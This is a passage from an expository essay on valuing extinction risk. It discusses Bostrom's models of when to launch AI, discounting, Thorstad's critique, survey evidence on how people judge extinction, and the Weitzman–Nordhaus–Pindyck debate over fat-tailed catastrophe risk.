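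(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40.

This is true whenever *x* is below about 97 percent.

Bostrom takes a person-affecting view in the model, counting only the interests of people alive today. He leaves future generations to later work and writes that the analysis does not, on its own, support any particular policy.

### Launching now or later

In Bostrom's next model, the risk of launching AI falls each year as safety research advances, while people continue to die at 2.5 percent a year. The choice is like that of a patient who can postpone surgery until surgeons become more skilled. The best time to launch is when the expected loss from another year of deaths equals the expected gain from lower risk.

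For example, suppose the risk starts at 20 percent and safety research removes a tenth of what remains each year. The best delay is then eight months, which lowers the risk to about 18.6 percent. Waiting another year would lower it by roughly two more percentage points. But 2.5 percent of people would die in that year, and about four-fifths of them, or two percent of everyone, would have survived a launch, so the extra year would lose about as many people as it saved.

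*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* gives the best delay for many combinations of starting risk and safety progress. In each cell below, the first figure assumes no discounting and the second assumes a 3 percent discount rate.

| Yearly cut in the remaining risk | Starting risk 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | none / none | none / none | none / 29 years | 14 years / 76 years |
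| 10% | none / none | 8 months / 2.6 years | 9.4 years / 11.3 years | 13.8 years / 15.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months / 8 months | 2.6 years / 2.6 years | 3.9 years / 3.9 years | 4.6 years / 4.6 years |

Most of the delays are short, because fast research soon lowers the risk and waiting achieves little when research is slow. The long delays come from high starting risks combined with slow progress, especially when future years count for less.

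Discounting future years of life also lowers the 97 percent figure. At 3 percent a year, a life expectancy of 1,400 years is worth about 33 years today, and one of 40 years is worth 18. If the choice is between launching now and never launching, the highest risk worth accepting falls to about 44 percent.

A launch can still be very dangerous after a short delay. One version of the model assumes that life after the launch is twice as good and that people are somewhat averse to gambling with their lives. If the risk starts at 50 percent and falls by 10 percent a year, this version leads to a launch after 8.4 years, when the chance that it kills everyone is still 20.6 percent.

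Bostrom also expects safety research to speed up once developers have a finished system to study, and then to slow down as they solve the easier problems. In one scenario, artificial general intelligence (AGI) is five years away and would carry a 20 percent risk today. The best plan is then to pause for about nine months once AGI exists. If developers could also choose how fast to get there, the best plan would be to build it immediately and then pause for 16 months.

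Tests could make such a pause more useful, because developers could launch early if a system kept passing and wait if it kept failing. In the same scenario, but with an unknown risk at the start of the pause, testing lengthens the average pause from 1.3 years to 3.2 and lowers the average risk at launch from 20.2 to 17.3 percent. In other scenarios it shortens the pause. Testing helps only if developers are willing to act on the results.

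### Do the extra years depend on superintelligence?

Most of the benefit in Bostrom's models comes from the assumption that people would live for 1,400 years. If people gained only 20 years, the highest acceptable risk in the simple model would drop from 97 to 33 percent. That figure is still high, but it also depends on the assumption that nothing else could provide the extra years.

Less powerful AI or ordinary medical research might slow aging without the same danger. Bostrom accepts that such a breakthrough could justify a much longer wait. In a scenario where AGI already exists and the starting risk is 50 percent, the best pause is 1.3 years. If medicine had already cut the death rate to 1 in 1,400 a year, the best pause would be 6.3 years, or almost 15 with a lower discount rate. But Bostrom doesn't estimate how likely the breakthrough is, so we can't tell how much weight to give the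 longer pauses.

### Who takes the risk, and who agrees to it?

The simple model uses only average life expectancy. Bostrom notes that *x* could also be the share of humanity that dies. If a launch were certain to kill 96 percent of people and give the rest 1,400 years each, the average would be 56 years. That is more than 40, so the launch would pass. Almost everyone would call this mass murder, which suggests that a rise in average life expectancy is not enough to justify a launch.

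Bostrom argues that people who are old, ill or poor have less to lose from an early launch and may not live to see a later one, while the young and healthy have time to wait. A government that gives extra weight to the worst off would therefore tend to launch sooner. Jones similarly expects poor people to accept more risk than rich people, because extra consumption is worth more to the poor. Neither argument shows that poor people would choose to take the risk, or that they would receive a fair share of the benefits.

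In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström objects that Bostrom says nothing about consent. He concedes that requiring everyone on Earth to agree may be too much to ask, since it would amount to a ban, but he argues that a solid majority of the world's population should agree before anyone takes such a risk. The surgery analogy supports his objection, because surgeons need the patient's consent even when the odds favor an operation.

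Growiec and Prettner give another reason to worry about who decides. The choice may fall to a few political leaders or heads of AI companies, who may be much more willing to gamble than most people. A calculation based on average preferences would then not describe the actual decision.

### What people want for their children and for humanity

An elderly person might gain from an early launch but prefer to wait for a grandchild's sake. Bostrom answers that young people also love their parents and grandparents, who cannot wait as long, so concern for family is probably "roughly a wash."

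That is a fair reply about relatives who are alive now, but Häggström also cares about future generations, and many people want humanity to continue after their own deaths. These are wishes of existing people, so even a government that served only the living would have reason to respect them. Häggström guesses that most people would refuse even a 1 percent chance of dying in an AI apocalypse in exchange for living to 1,000. Neither his guess nor Bostrom's opposing view is supported by a survey.

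In online discussion of the paper, Bostrom agreed that people have such wishes and said that the person-affecting view might be only one part of a more plausible moral outlook. He also argued that governments in practice give far more weight to living citizens than to people in the distant future. Even if this is true, it doesn't show that citizens are indifferent to extinction.

Even a modest concern for humanity's future would change the timing a lot. Suppose again that the risk starts at 20 percent and falls by a tenth each year. If people would give up a tenth of their own life expectancy to make humanity safer, they could wait almost 11 years instead of eight months, and the risk at launch would be about 6 percent instead of nearly 19.

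Häggström fears that policymakers will take the paper literally and use it to justify racing ahead. Bostrom worries instead that a badly designed pause could push development into secret military programs or less careful countries, and that a temporary ban could become permanent. These risks are reasons to design a pause carefully, but Bostrom does not estimate how likely any of them is, so they cannot show that racing ahead would be safer.

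### The same rule can support caution or haste

Jones, Bostrom, and Growiec and Prettner all choose the option with the highest expected value, but they would reach different conclusions about a single 10 percent risk of extinction. The risk is worth taking in Bostrom's simple model but not in Growiec and Prettner's baseline. In Jones's model, at a risk aversion of 2, it is not worth taking if AI brings only wealth, but it is if AI also doubles life expectancy.

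Under an ordinary expected-value test, whether anyone should build AI depends on how much extra wealth is worth to people who already have a fair amount, whether AI would help them live much longer, and whose lives count. The last question matters even more to people who hold the total view, which counts everyone who might live in the future.

The models give more similar results for safety research. Growiec and Prettner calculate that, at a risk aversion of 1, the planner would give up 87.5 percent of consumption every year to remove a 10 percent chance of immediate extinction. With consumption growing by 30 percent a year, this would leave it only about seven years behind where it would otherwise have been.

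Bostrom's timing model also implies that faster safety research is extremely valuable, although it takes the speed of research as given. Suppose the starting risk is 50 percent. If research removes 1 percent of the remaining risk each year, the best choice without discounting is to launch immediately, which gives people an expected 700 years of life. If research removes 10 percent a year, the best choice is to wait 9.4 years, which raises life expectancy to about 910 years. Even someone who cared only about living as long as possible would have a strong reason to fund the research.

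## Is extinction worse than the deaths it involves?

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit asked readers to compare peace, a war that kills 99 percent of humanity, and a war that kills everyone. Nearly anyone would rank them in that order, from best to worst. Parfit then asked whether the difference between peace and the 99 percent war was greater than the difference between that war and extinction. He expected most people to say yes, but he thought the second difference was much greater.

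Extinction would kill only about 80 million more people than the 99 percent war, so Parfit's view would be wrong if only the number of deaths mattered. But the survivors of that war could rebuild, and their descendants might live for millions of years. Parfit thought losing that future mattered far more than the additional deaths.

### Bostrom's case for giving extinction priority

Nick Bostrom turned this judgment into a rule for setting priorities. His 2003 paper *Astronomical Waste* argued that even people who want humanity to flourish as soon as possible should care much more about safety than speed. If the usable future lasts a billion years, a delay of 10 million years wastes 1 percent of it, the same expected loss as a one-percentage-point rise in the chance of extinction. Bostrom concluded that for people who want to maximize total wellbeing, reducing existential risk should be "priority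 number one, two, three and four" (quoted in *Beyond Existential Risk*, an article from the research group Forethought).

His 2026 paper on superintelligence, which often favors a launch within a few years, counts only people alive today.

Bostrom (2013) quantified the argument in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*. If a billion people live on Earth at any time for the next billion years, each for a century, there will be 10^16 future lives. Lowering the chance of extinction by one-millionth of one percentage point, or 10^-8, would then save 100 million lives in expectation. Bostrom proposed a rule of thumb, *maxipok*, that people acting for the good of everyone should maximize the probability of an "OK outcome," meaning any outcome without an existential catastrophe.

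In *Global Priority Setting and Existential Risk*, the philosopher Nick Beckstead identifies four ethical claims on which the case for prioritizing existential risk depends, and he accepts all of them: it is important that people exist in the future, each extra period of flourishing matters no less than the one before, we should not discount future benefits, and we should maximize expected value even in a single gamble with a tiny chance of success. Rejecting any one of these claims can weaken the case.

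Some people who share Beckstead's concern for the distant future still reject maxipok. *Beyond Existential Risk* argues that many other ways of improving that future have comparable expected value.

### How discounting shrinks the future

The economist Andrew Leigh, a member of the Australian government, restated the case in economic terms in the Australian Treasury's *The economics of human extinction* (2026), the text of a lecture he gave that May. Economists commonly measure a society's welfare, *W*, by adding up wellbeing over time:

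*W* = the expected sum, over all future years *t*, of e^(−ρ*t*) × *u*(*c*) × *S*

Here *u*(*c*) is the wellbeing people get from consumption in year *t*, and ρ is the discount rate. The survival term *S* is 1 while humanity exists and 0 after extinction. Consumption falls during a war or recession and later recovers, but after extinction *S* stays at 0, so later years add nothing.

Leigh concludes that extinction differs from other disasters in structure as well as scale. The formula does treat extinction as permanent, but how much worse that makes it depends on the discount rate, ρ. If wellbeing holds steady, the future is worth 1/ρ years of present wellbeing, or 100 years at 1 percent and 20 years at 5 percent. A disaster that halved wellbeing for 50 years would remove about 20 years' worth at 1 percent and 9 years' worth at 5 percent. Extinction is therefore about five times as bad as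 that disaster at 1 percent, but only about twice as bad at 5 percent. At 0 percent, the loss from extinction is unlimited unless the future is finite.

The table shows how many future lives count for as much as one life today.

| Discount rate | 100 years from now | 500 years from now |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 1 |
| 1% | 2.7 | 145 |
| 2% | 7.2 | 20,000 |
| 5% | 132 | 39 billion |

At a discount rate of 0 percent, a life 500 years from now counts as much as a life today. At 1 percent it counts less than a hundredth as much, and at 5 percent it counts for almost nothing. Leigh points out that a 5 percent rate also makes Christopher Columbus's life worth more than the lives of all 8 billion people alive today, which few people would accept.

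Economists have a good reason to discount future money, because an extra dollar will do less for people in the future if they are richer. But being richer does not make their lives worth less. Governments discount lives anyway, partly because they could invest the money they would spend on saving lives now and use the returns to help people later. This is a sensible reason to postpone some spending, but a weak reason to postpone protection against extinction, since nobody would be left to benefit from the returns if humanity went extinct.

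Another reason is *pure time preference*, the view that a benefit matters less just because it comes later. The philosopher David Thorstad notes in *High risk, low reward* that many philosophers find this hard to justify. A government might still reply that its citizens care more about the near future and that it should follow their preferences. A less controversial reason is uncertainty about whether the people who would benefit will ever exist.

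### AI extinction compared with a climate disaster

The choice between the total view and a person-affecting view matters most when one disaster is permanent and the other is not. Suppose AI might kill all 8 billion people, while extreme climate change might kill 2 billion. After the climate disaster, the population would recover steadily over a century. The average person has about 40 years left to live.

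| What counts | Loss from AI extinction | Loss from the climate disaster | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years of life lost by people alive today | 320 billion | 80 billion | 4 |
| All years of life, if humanity would otherwise last 400 more years | 3.2 trillion | 100 billion | 32 |
| All years of life, with Bostrom's billion people for a billion years | 10^18 | 100 billion | 10 million |

The first row applies on a strict person-affecting view, which holds that extinction does no harm to people who never come into existence. A 1 percent chance of extinction from AI is then about as bad as a 4 percent chance of the climate disaster. That factor of four may be too high, because the 6 billion survivors of the climate disaster might suffer badly. If the disaster made the rest of their lives half as good, the factor would fall to 1.6.

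On the total view, the answer depends on how long humanity would otherwise survive. If it would survive another 400 years, a 1 percent chance of extinction from AI is about as bad as a 32 percent chance of the climate disaster. If it would survive for Bostrom's billion years, even a one-in-a-million chance of extinction is worse than the certainty of the climate disaster.

The total view can still give climate change a high priority because of its effect on the risk of extinction. Shulman and Thornley point out that extreme warming could worsen international conflict, push governments toward risky technological fixes and leave humanity less able to survive other catastrophes. If the climate disaster raised the later chance of extinction by one percentage point, that increase would account for nearly all of the disaster's badness on Bostrom's figures, and the 2 billion deaths would account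 for very little. Many people would consider this a serious fault in the total view.

Another difficulty, which Parfit himself stressed, is that if more wellbeing is always better, a vast population whose lives are barely worth living could be better than a smaller one whose members are all very happy. On the total view, extinction is also a loss only if the future would contain more good than bad. Leigh notes that one researcher argues most wild animals may suffer more than they flourish, so counting animals could change the result. Humans might matter to those animals mainly because people could one day reduce that suffering.

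Leigh nonetheless finds it hard to believe that additional good lives have no value. People want to be good ancestors, and parents dream about their great-great-grandchildren. But these wishes of living people do not show that unborn people's lives should count as much as their own.

### Thorstad's objection

Someone who gives future lives full weight must still allow for the chance that those lives never happen. If the annual risk of extinction is a constant *r*, the chance of surviving *t* years is (1 − *r*)^*t*. Adding up these chances over all future years gives an expected survival of about 1/*r* years. At a risk of 1 percent a year, humanity can expect about 100 more years, and at 0.1 percent about 1,000. Bostrom's billion years would require an annual risk of about one in a billion.

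Thorstad uses this kind of model to argue that believing extinction is likely can weaken the case for giving it priority. If the risk of extinction is *r* every year, removing this year's risk raises the chance of reaching next year by *r*. Reaching next year is worth about 1/*r* more years of survival. The expected gain is therefore *r* × 1/*r*, or about one year, whatever the risk is, since a higher risk gives us more danger to remove but shortens the expected future in proportion.

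*High risk, low reward* measures the risk per century. Halving this century's risk is worth half a century of human life, whether the risk falls from 20 to 10 percent or from 2 to 1 percent.

Half a century of life for 8 billion people is 400 billion years. If we counted only the people alive today, lowering the risk from 20 to 10 percent would save about 32 billion years. Including future generations therefore makes the reduction about 12 times as valuable, which is a large difference but far from enough to make every other problem trivial.

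Reducing extinction risk is worth more if later centuries are better or more populous than this one, but a high risk still limits how much more. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth, from 20 to 18 percent, is worth a tenth of the present century if all centuries are equally valuable. If their value grows with the square of their number, so that the tenth century is 100 times as valuable as the first, the same cut is worth 4.5 times as much as the present century. With the same growth but a starting risk of 0.2 percent, cutting the risk by a tenth would be worth almost 50,000 times as much as the present century.

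Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, applies this to an actual estimate. The biosecurity researchers Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie considered a $250 billion program that reduces the risk of extinction from biological threats by a relative 1 percent. They assumed that, without extinction, 10 billion people would live on Earth at any time for a million years. At their highest estimate of the risk, 2 percent per century, each year of life the program saves costs 12.5 cents.

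But other dangers could end humanity first. If the total risk is 20 percent per century, the cost rises to $50 per year of life. If the program lowers the biological risk only in this century, the cost is $250. Thorstad compares these figures with about $100 for the best global health charities.

The program no longer looks better than every alternative, but $250 is still far below the $100,000 that some health economists assign to a year in good health. Thorstad's correction weakens the claim that existential risk should come before everything else, but it provides much less support for the view that governments should ignore that risk.

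### Does the danger ever pass?

Thorstad accepts that the huge values return if the risk is high now but soon falls to a very low level and stays there. He calls this the *time of perils* hypothesis. By analogy, a person who has a 20 percent chance of dying on each day of one weekend, but can otherwise expect a long life, should do almost anything to survive until Monday. If the same danger lasted all year, the person would almost certainly die anyway and might do better to enjoy the time left.

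The table, based on the model in *High risk, low reward*, gives the value of cutting this century's risk from 20 to 18 percent. The values are in centuries of human life.

| Risk per century once the danger has passed | Danger lasts 2 centuries | 5 centuries | 10 centuries | 20 centuries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 16 | 8.3 | 2.8 | 0.4 |
| 0.01% | 160 | 82 | 26.9 | 3.0 |

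Thorstad doubts that the risk will fall this far. People who think it is high usually blame new technology, and technology will keep advancing. Carl Sagan and Toby Ord hoped that humanity would grow wiser, but Thorstad finds little detail on how that would happen or how much it would help. Settling other planets would protect humanity from asteroids, but probably not from a hostile superintelligence. The economist Leopold Aschenbrenner argues that richer societies will spend more on safety because they have more to lose. Thorstad answers that Aschenbrenner's model assumes countries spend the best possible amount, but in practice each country would rather let others pay.

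These doubts don't cover the possibility most relevant to AI, which Thorstad explicitly sets aside. An AI able to kill everyone might, if it shared human goals, also be able to prevent wars, pandemics and the release of other dangerous AI. If so, surviving the arrival of advanced AI could end the dangerous period within decades. This is a serious gap, since AI is the largest risk in Ord's estimates. But the AI would have to remain safe and effective for thousands of years, and giving one system that much control could itself be the kind of permanent loss that people fear.

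Defenders of Bostrom's view also have a more general reply, which doesn't require believing the time of perils hypothesis. Suppose there is only a 10 percent chance that the danger passes in two centuries and the risk then falls to 0.01 percent per century. Cutting today's risk from 20 to 18 percent would still be worth 10 percent of 160 centuries, or 16 centuries. Beckstead, as quoted in *Extinction risk and longtermism*, thinks it would be overconfident to be nearly sure either that humanity will survive for a billion years or that it won't.

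The same article adds that even a constant risk may be lower than people assume. The economist Nicholas Stern used a figure of 0.1 percent a year, which another economist, Yew-Kwang Ng, considered at least ten times too high. Someone who finds 0.1 and 0.01 percent equally credible should expect humanity to last about 5,500 years, the average of 1,000 years at the higher risk and 10,000 at the lower. Averaging the two risks first would suggest only about 1,800 years, because it leaves out the chance that the risk is as low as 0.01 percent.

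Together, the replies show that Thorstad's result depends on confidence that the risk will stay high. They do not justify Bostrom's figure of 10^16 lives, which assumes that humanity will survive for a billion years if it avoids extinction now. To have even a one-in-100-million chance of lasting that long, humanity would need an average extinction risk below about two in a million per century.

### How the public judges extinction

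Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, tested Parfit's guess about what most people think. They asked participants to rank three outcomes from best to worst: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80 percent of people, and one that kills everyone. They used 80 percent instead of Parfit's 99 to make recovery more plausible. Participants who ranked the outcomes in that order then said whether the difference was greater between the first two or the last two. The researchers counted those who chose the last two as finding extinction *uniquely bad*.

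They also tested four other versions. One replaced people with zebras, and another replaced death with sterility. A third reminded participants that humanity could have a long future unless everyone died. The last described a future without war, crime or sadness if humanity survived. The samples were 1,251 members of the British public, 855 members of the US public, 196 Oxford students and 71 people who considered existential risk the most important cause.

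| Share who found extinction uniquely bad | Britain | United States | Oxford students | People focused on existential risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No prompt | 23% | 19% | 37% | 86% |
| Zebras | 44% | 35% | – | – |
| Sterility | 47% | 29% | – | – |
| Reminder of the long term | 50% | 39% | – | – |
| Very good future | 77% | 67% | 77% | 95% |

Parfit was right about how most people judge extinction. Schubert and colleagues think people focus on the victims and forget the long-term consequences. Their results support this, since more participants judged extinction uniquely bad when the question was about zebras or when they were reminded of the long-term consequences. But even with the reminder, half of the British participants and 61 percent of the Americans still considered the first 80 percent of deaths the greater loss, and some of them may disagree with Parfit. Describing a perfect future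 had a larger effect on participants' answers, but nobody can promise such a future.

*Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* (Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, 2026) surveyed people in the United States and China. Between 66 and 70 percent said extinction within about a century would be bad, compared with the 78 percent of 183 Americans who called extinction bad in the 2019 study. The article does not report repeating the comparison between 80 and 100 percent, so it neither confirms nor undermines the main result.

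The priority people give to reducing extinction risk depends a lot on the question they are asked. In one US sample, 63 percent agreed that it should be society's very highest priority. When another US sample ranked it against seven other issues, it came sixth, below healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order. Americans' median estimate of the chance of extinction was 5 percent, while the median chance they said would make it deserve top priority was 30 percent. The Chinese medians were 15 and 40 percent.

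Coleman and colleagues also taught some participants to multiply probabilities by consequences. This training did not make them give extinction a higher priority, but it lowered their median estimate of its likelihood from 12 to 5 percent.

### What would voters accept?

Shulman and Thornley argue that Bostrom's reasoning "overshoots" as a guide for governments. With 10^16 future lives at stake, lowering the risk of extinction by one in a million is worth 10 billion lives, more than the number of people alive today. That would justify almost any sacrifice by the present generation, unless the sacrifice also endangered the future.

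Shulman and Thornley describe how far a government might go to prevent extinction. It could pay scientists large salaries to stay away from any technology with even a very small chance of causing extinction. It could build underground colonies whose residents never leave and who train to restart civilization. To pay for this, it would raise taxes and cut pensions, medical care and parks. Very cautious regulation could also deprive people of new cures. Shulman and Thornley think that voters would remove any government that tried this, and that governments have moral reasons not to impose it on them.

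Survey answers suggest that people would accept some sacrifice to reduce extinction risk. In one of Coleman and colleagues' US samples, the median participant wanted the world to spend 11 percent of its income on this. But the same group thought the world already spent 2 percent, and saying that the world should pay is much easier than voting for higher taxes. The low ranking of extinction risk against healthcare and poverty is probably a better guide to how people would vote.

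Voters' refusal would not show that the total view is wrong. Leigh notes that future people cannot vote, sue or buy insurance, although they have the most to lose from extinction. A supporter of stronger measures could say that today's voters have a conflict of interest. *Extinction of the human species*, a 2025 review, reports the opposite concern, that focusing on hypothetical future lives distracts from catastrophes that marginalized and indigenous peoples already face.

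Shulman and Thornley believe that ordinary cost-benefit analysis would reduce existential risk almost as much as the extreme policy. They say the best measures already pass a cost-benefit test and further measures would achieve much less. This is plausible for their pandemic measures but less certain for AI. If the most effective precaution were a long delay in developing powerful AI, people who count only those alive today might reject it because those people would miss out on cures, while supporters of the total view would accept it.

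Ordinary analysis can also count what citizens would pay for moral reasons. If each American would give $5 a year to protect humanity's future, the government could justify spending $1.65 billion a year on measures that do little for people alive today. Shulman and Thornley's main example is refuges where a small group could survive a catastrophe and later rebuild. Refuges would make sense against a pandemic or a nuclear winter but might not protect anyone from a hostile AI that could search for survivors.

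## What happens when the worst outcomes dominate the calculation?

Jones, Bostrom and Thorstad could all calculate expected values because the losses in their models, however large, were finite. In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, the economist Martin Weitzman (2009) argued that under certain conditions the expected loss from some catastrophes has no finite value, so ordinary cost-benefit analysis gives no usable answer. He called this result the *dismal theorem*. His subject was climate change, but he included "runaway computer systems" in a short list of comparable dangers.

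### How a fat tail works

Two forecasts can agree about ordinary outcomes and differ enormously about extreme ones. *Fat-Tailed Uncertainty in the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (Weitzman, 2011) compares a bell curve with a *Pareto distribution* for the warming that a doubling of carbon dioxide would eventually cause. Both give a 50 percent chance of at least 3°C and a 15 percent chance of at least 4.5°C. But the chance of 10°C or more is less than one in a million under the bell curve and 1.4 percent under the Pareto distribution. The Pareto distribution has a *fat tail*, which means that probability falls only slowly as outcomes become more extreme.

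An invented case shows why this matters. Suppose a disaster has a size X of at least 1, and the chance that X exceeds any larger number *x* is *x*^−2. The chance of a disaster larger than 10 is then 1 in 100, and the chance of one larger than 100 is 1 in 10,000. Suppose also that the harm is X cubed, so a disaster ten times as large does a thousand times as much harm. The probability density of X is 2/*x*^3. An analyst who ignores every disaster larger than some cut-off M therefore gets an expected harm of

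∫ from 1 to M of *x*^3 × (2/*x*^3) d*x* = 2(M − 1).

If the calculation excludes disasters larger than 100, the expected harm is 198. Raising the cut-off to 1,000 increases it to 1,998. Disasters between those two sizes have a combined probability of only about 1 in 10,000, yet including them raises the expected harm about tenfold, and the analyst has no basis in the problem itself for choosing a cut-off.

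| | Cut-off at 100 | Cut-off at 1,000 | No cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fat tail, harm grows as X cubed | 198 | 1,998 | Infinite |
| Fat tail, harm grows in proportion to X | 1.98 | 1.998 | 2 |
| Thin tail, harm grows as X cubed | 16 | 16 | 16 |

In the last row, the chance of exceeding *x* is e^(1−*x*), which shrinks so fast that the largest disasters add almost nothing to the expected harm. The middle row shows that even with a fat tail, the worst outcomes dominate only if the harm grows quickly enough, in this case at least as fast as the square of X.

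### From limited data to an infinite loss

Weitzman assumes that future consumption growth follows a bell curve of unknown width. Economists can estimate the width from past observations, but they have to allow for the chance that the curve is wider than they estimate. Averaging over all the possible widths produces Student's t-distribution, which looks almost the same as the bell curve in the middle but has a fat tail. More data make the tail thinner, but no finite amount removes it, because catastrophes are rare and the record contains hardly any.

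A further loss matters more to people who have already lost a lot. At a risk aversion of 2, each halving of consumption makes an extra dollar four times as valuable.

Larger losses are less likely, but each halving of consumption makes a dollar four times as valuable. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of consumption halving at least *h* times falls in proportion to *h*^−10. Two halvings are then about a thousand times less likely than one, which easily outweighs the fourfold rise in the value of a dollar. But 51 halvings are only 18 percent less likely than 50, and the value of a dollar still quadruples. After the eighth halving, each further one adds more to the expected value of a dollar than the one before it, so that expected value is infinite. Taken literally, this result means that people should give up nearly everything they have today to make the catastrophe less likely.

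Weitzman did not recommend this. In the example, someone who now consumes $56,000 a year would have about $220 after eight halvings, and would probably starve. He therefore set a minimum level of consumption, at which people die, and derived it from the value they put on survival. If survival is worth 100 times a year's consumption, the minimum is about 1 percent of today's level, and if it is worth 1,000 times, the minimum is about 0.1 percent.

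With a floor, the answer is finite. Under the formal theorem, it grows without limit as the value of survival rises, however much data people have collected. Economists have a rough idea of what individuals will pay to avoid their own deaths, but nobody knows the right figure for the survival of civilization.

### Nordhaus's objections

William Nordhaus, who built one of the best-known economic models of climate change, thought the theorem applied only under special conditions. The value of an extra dollar has to rise without limit as consumption approaches zero, and extreme losses have to be likely enough for that rise to matter.

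Nordhaus (2010), in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, called the first condition unrealistic. Under it, the world would have to pay $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid even if the chance of an impact were 1 in 10^1,000,000. In practice, he argued, societies accept a tiny chance of catastrophe when preventing it would be ruinously expensive.

To test the second condition, he examined economic collapses in 188 countries between 1950 and 2007. In his full sample of disasters, the chance that output fell below a fraction *c* of its earlier level was roughly proportional to *c*^4.2. For the largest collapses, the exponent was about 2.3. Using 3 as a representative exponent, he calculated that the expected value of a dollar would be infinite only if risk aversion were at least 4, which he considered too high.

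That threshold seems to be too high by one. If the chance of consumption falling below *c* is *c*^3, the average of 1/*c*^3 is infinite, so a risk aversion of 3 is enough. With the exponent for the largest collapses, 2.3 would be enough, which is within the range of 1 to 3 that Jones considered for AI. Nordhaus's data therefore do not rule out the theorem. They do not confirm it either, because the estimate for the largest collapses depends on very few cases, and because a ruined country can get help from abroad while a ruined planet cannot.

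Nordhaus also disputed Weitzman's climate figures. Weitzman had assumed a 5 percent chance of more than 10°C of warming and a 1 percent chance of more than 20°C, starting from an average of the upper estimates in 22 studies. Nordhaus pointed out that the least precise studies inflate such an average. He used ice-core records to put the upper limit at about 12°C for a doubling of carbon dioxide.

Of his objections, the most useful for other hazards is that the theorem leaves out policy. If no available measure could prevent the worst outcomes, they would add the same loss to every option, so a government could not use them to choose.

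### Pindyck's limit and Weitzman's answer

Pindyck (2010), in *Fat Tails, Thin Tails, and Climate Change Policy*, accepted that the distribution of outcomes might have a fat tail but denied that a dollar could ever be infinitely valuable. Near-zero consumption usually means death, and people would give up a very large but finite amount to avoid death.

He compared a thin-tailed and a fat-tailed forecast of warming, each with about a 10 percent chance of 4.5°C or more. In his model, T degrees of warming divides consumption by 1 + T, so 10°C destroys 91 percent of it. He then assumed that the value of an extra dollar stops rising at some level of warming. The table shows the expected value of an extra dollar under his formulas with a risk aversion of 2, where 1 is its value without warming.

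| Value of a dollar stops rising at | Thin-tailed forecast | Fat-tailed forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 5°C | 10.4 | 7.9 |
| 10°C | 12.6 | 12.8 |
| 20°C | 13.0 | 20.8 |
| 50°C | 13.0 | 39.3 |
| Never | 13.0 | Infinite |

Any limit makes the answer finite. With a limit at 5°C, the thin-tailed forecast gives a stronger case for cutting emissions than the fat-tailed one, because it assigns a higher probability to warming of 2°C to 4°C. Pindyck concluded that the whole range of outcomes matters, and that knowing whether the tail is fat is not enough to decide how much to spend.

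All three economists published papers in the same journal in 2011. In his, Weitzman called infinity "a side show." He wrote that economists can remove it by setting a limit, but their results then depend on where they set it, and they have little evidence to guide them. Pindyck's own model supports this point. Moving the limit from 10°C to 20°C raises the value of a dollar by 62 percent on the fat-tailed forecast and by 3 percent on the thin-tailed one.

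Weitzman made the same complaint about the formulas that economists use for climate damage. Nordhaus's formula, which was not designed for such high temperatures, gives a loss of only 19 percent of output at 10°C of warming. An economy that grew by 2 percent a year for two centuries would then be 44 times its present size instead of 55 times, which is like cutting annual growth from 2 to 1.9 percent. But Weitzman cites a study in which warming of 11°C to 12°C would leave more than half of today's population living in places where the heat could sometimes kill a person in about six hours, so very large losses would be possible even if warming could not exceed 12°C.

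He wanted economists to keep using cost-benefit analysis, but to show how their results change under different assumptions about the extremes and to research those extremes more. He also thought that a policymaker who found a fat-tailed and a thin-tailed forecast equally credible should lean toward the fat-tailed one. This follows from ordinary averaging. In the invented case above, giving equal weight to expected harms of 1,998 and 16 produces an expected harm of 1,007.

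The objections refute the claim that the expected loss is infinite, at least for people who put a finite value on survival, but not Weitzman's more modest claim that the answer can depend heavily on assumptions nobody can check.

### Does the theorem apply to AI?

The theorem depends on the fact that warming can always be slightly worse, with more harm at each step. Human extinction lacks this feature because it is a single outcome with a single probability. The people now alive would lose about 320 billion years of life, so a 1 percent chance of extinction is an expected loss of 3.2 billion years, with no worse outcomes to add. Counting future generations makes the loss much larger, but it is still finite if humanity's future is finite.

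Weitzman includes a case of this kind. Suppose there is a 0.5 percent chance of a catastrophe that ends all life. If *q* is that chance and λ is the value of survival as a multiple of consumption, then at a risk aversion of 2 the share of consumption worth giving up to remove the danger is

*q*λ / (1 + *q*λ).

The share is 83 percent when survival is worth 1,000 times consumption, and 33 percent when it is worth 100 times. Both figures are very large, and neither depends on a fat tail. Jones's results for AI do not need the theorem, since he multiplies a finite value of life by one probability. As Pindyck says of climate change, a near-existential threat justifies action if it is not totally improbable and people can reduce it, whatever the shape of the tail.

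The shortage of evidence also affects AI, but it is a smaller problem there. In Weitzman's argument, averaging over the possible widths of a curve creates a fat tail, whereas averaging over the possible probabilities of extinction only produces another probability. Giving equal weight to the superforecasters' 0.38 percent and the AI experts' 3 percent, for example, yields 1.69 percent. That estimate could be several times too high or too low, which matters a great deal for how much to spend, but an error of that kind cannot make the expected loss infinite.

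Fat tails may be more relevant to AI disasters that fall short of extinction, because these could be any size. Suppose, for illustration, that every AI disaster kills at least 1,000 people, and that the chance of one killing more than *x* people is √(1,000/*x*), up to all of humanity. The mean death toll is then about 5.7 million. But 84 percent of expected deaths come from disasters that kill more than a tenth of humanity, and only about one disaster in 900 is that large. A record of 100 disasters would have an 89 percent chance of including none that large.

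A government that used such a record to judge the danger would miss most of it and could choose the wrong remedy. A safety rule that prevented all but the largest of every 900 disasters would avoid only 16 percent of the expected deaths. Nobody knows whether AI disasters would follow a curve like this one, and a curve with a thin tail would give a very different result.

### When several catastrophes threaten at once

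A government that faces several catastrophes may also be unable to pay to prevent them all, even if it can put a finite value on preventing each. Pindyck imagined 12 catastrophes, each of which people would give up 10 percent of GDP to avoid. They cannot spend 120 percent of GDP, so they have to choose which ones to prevent.

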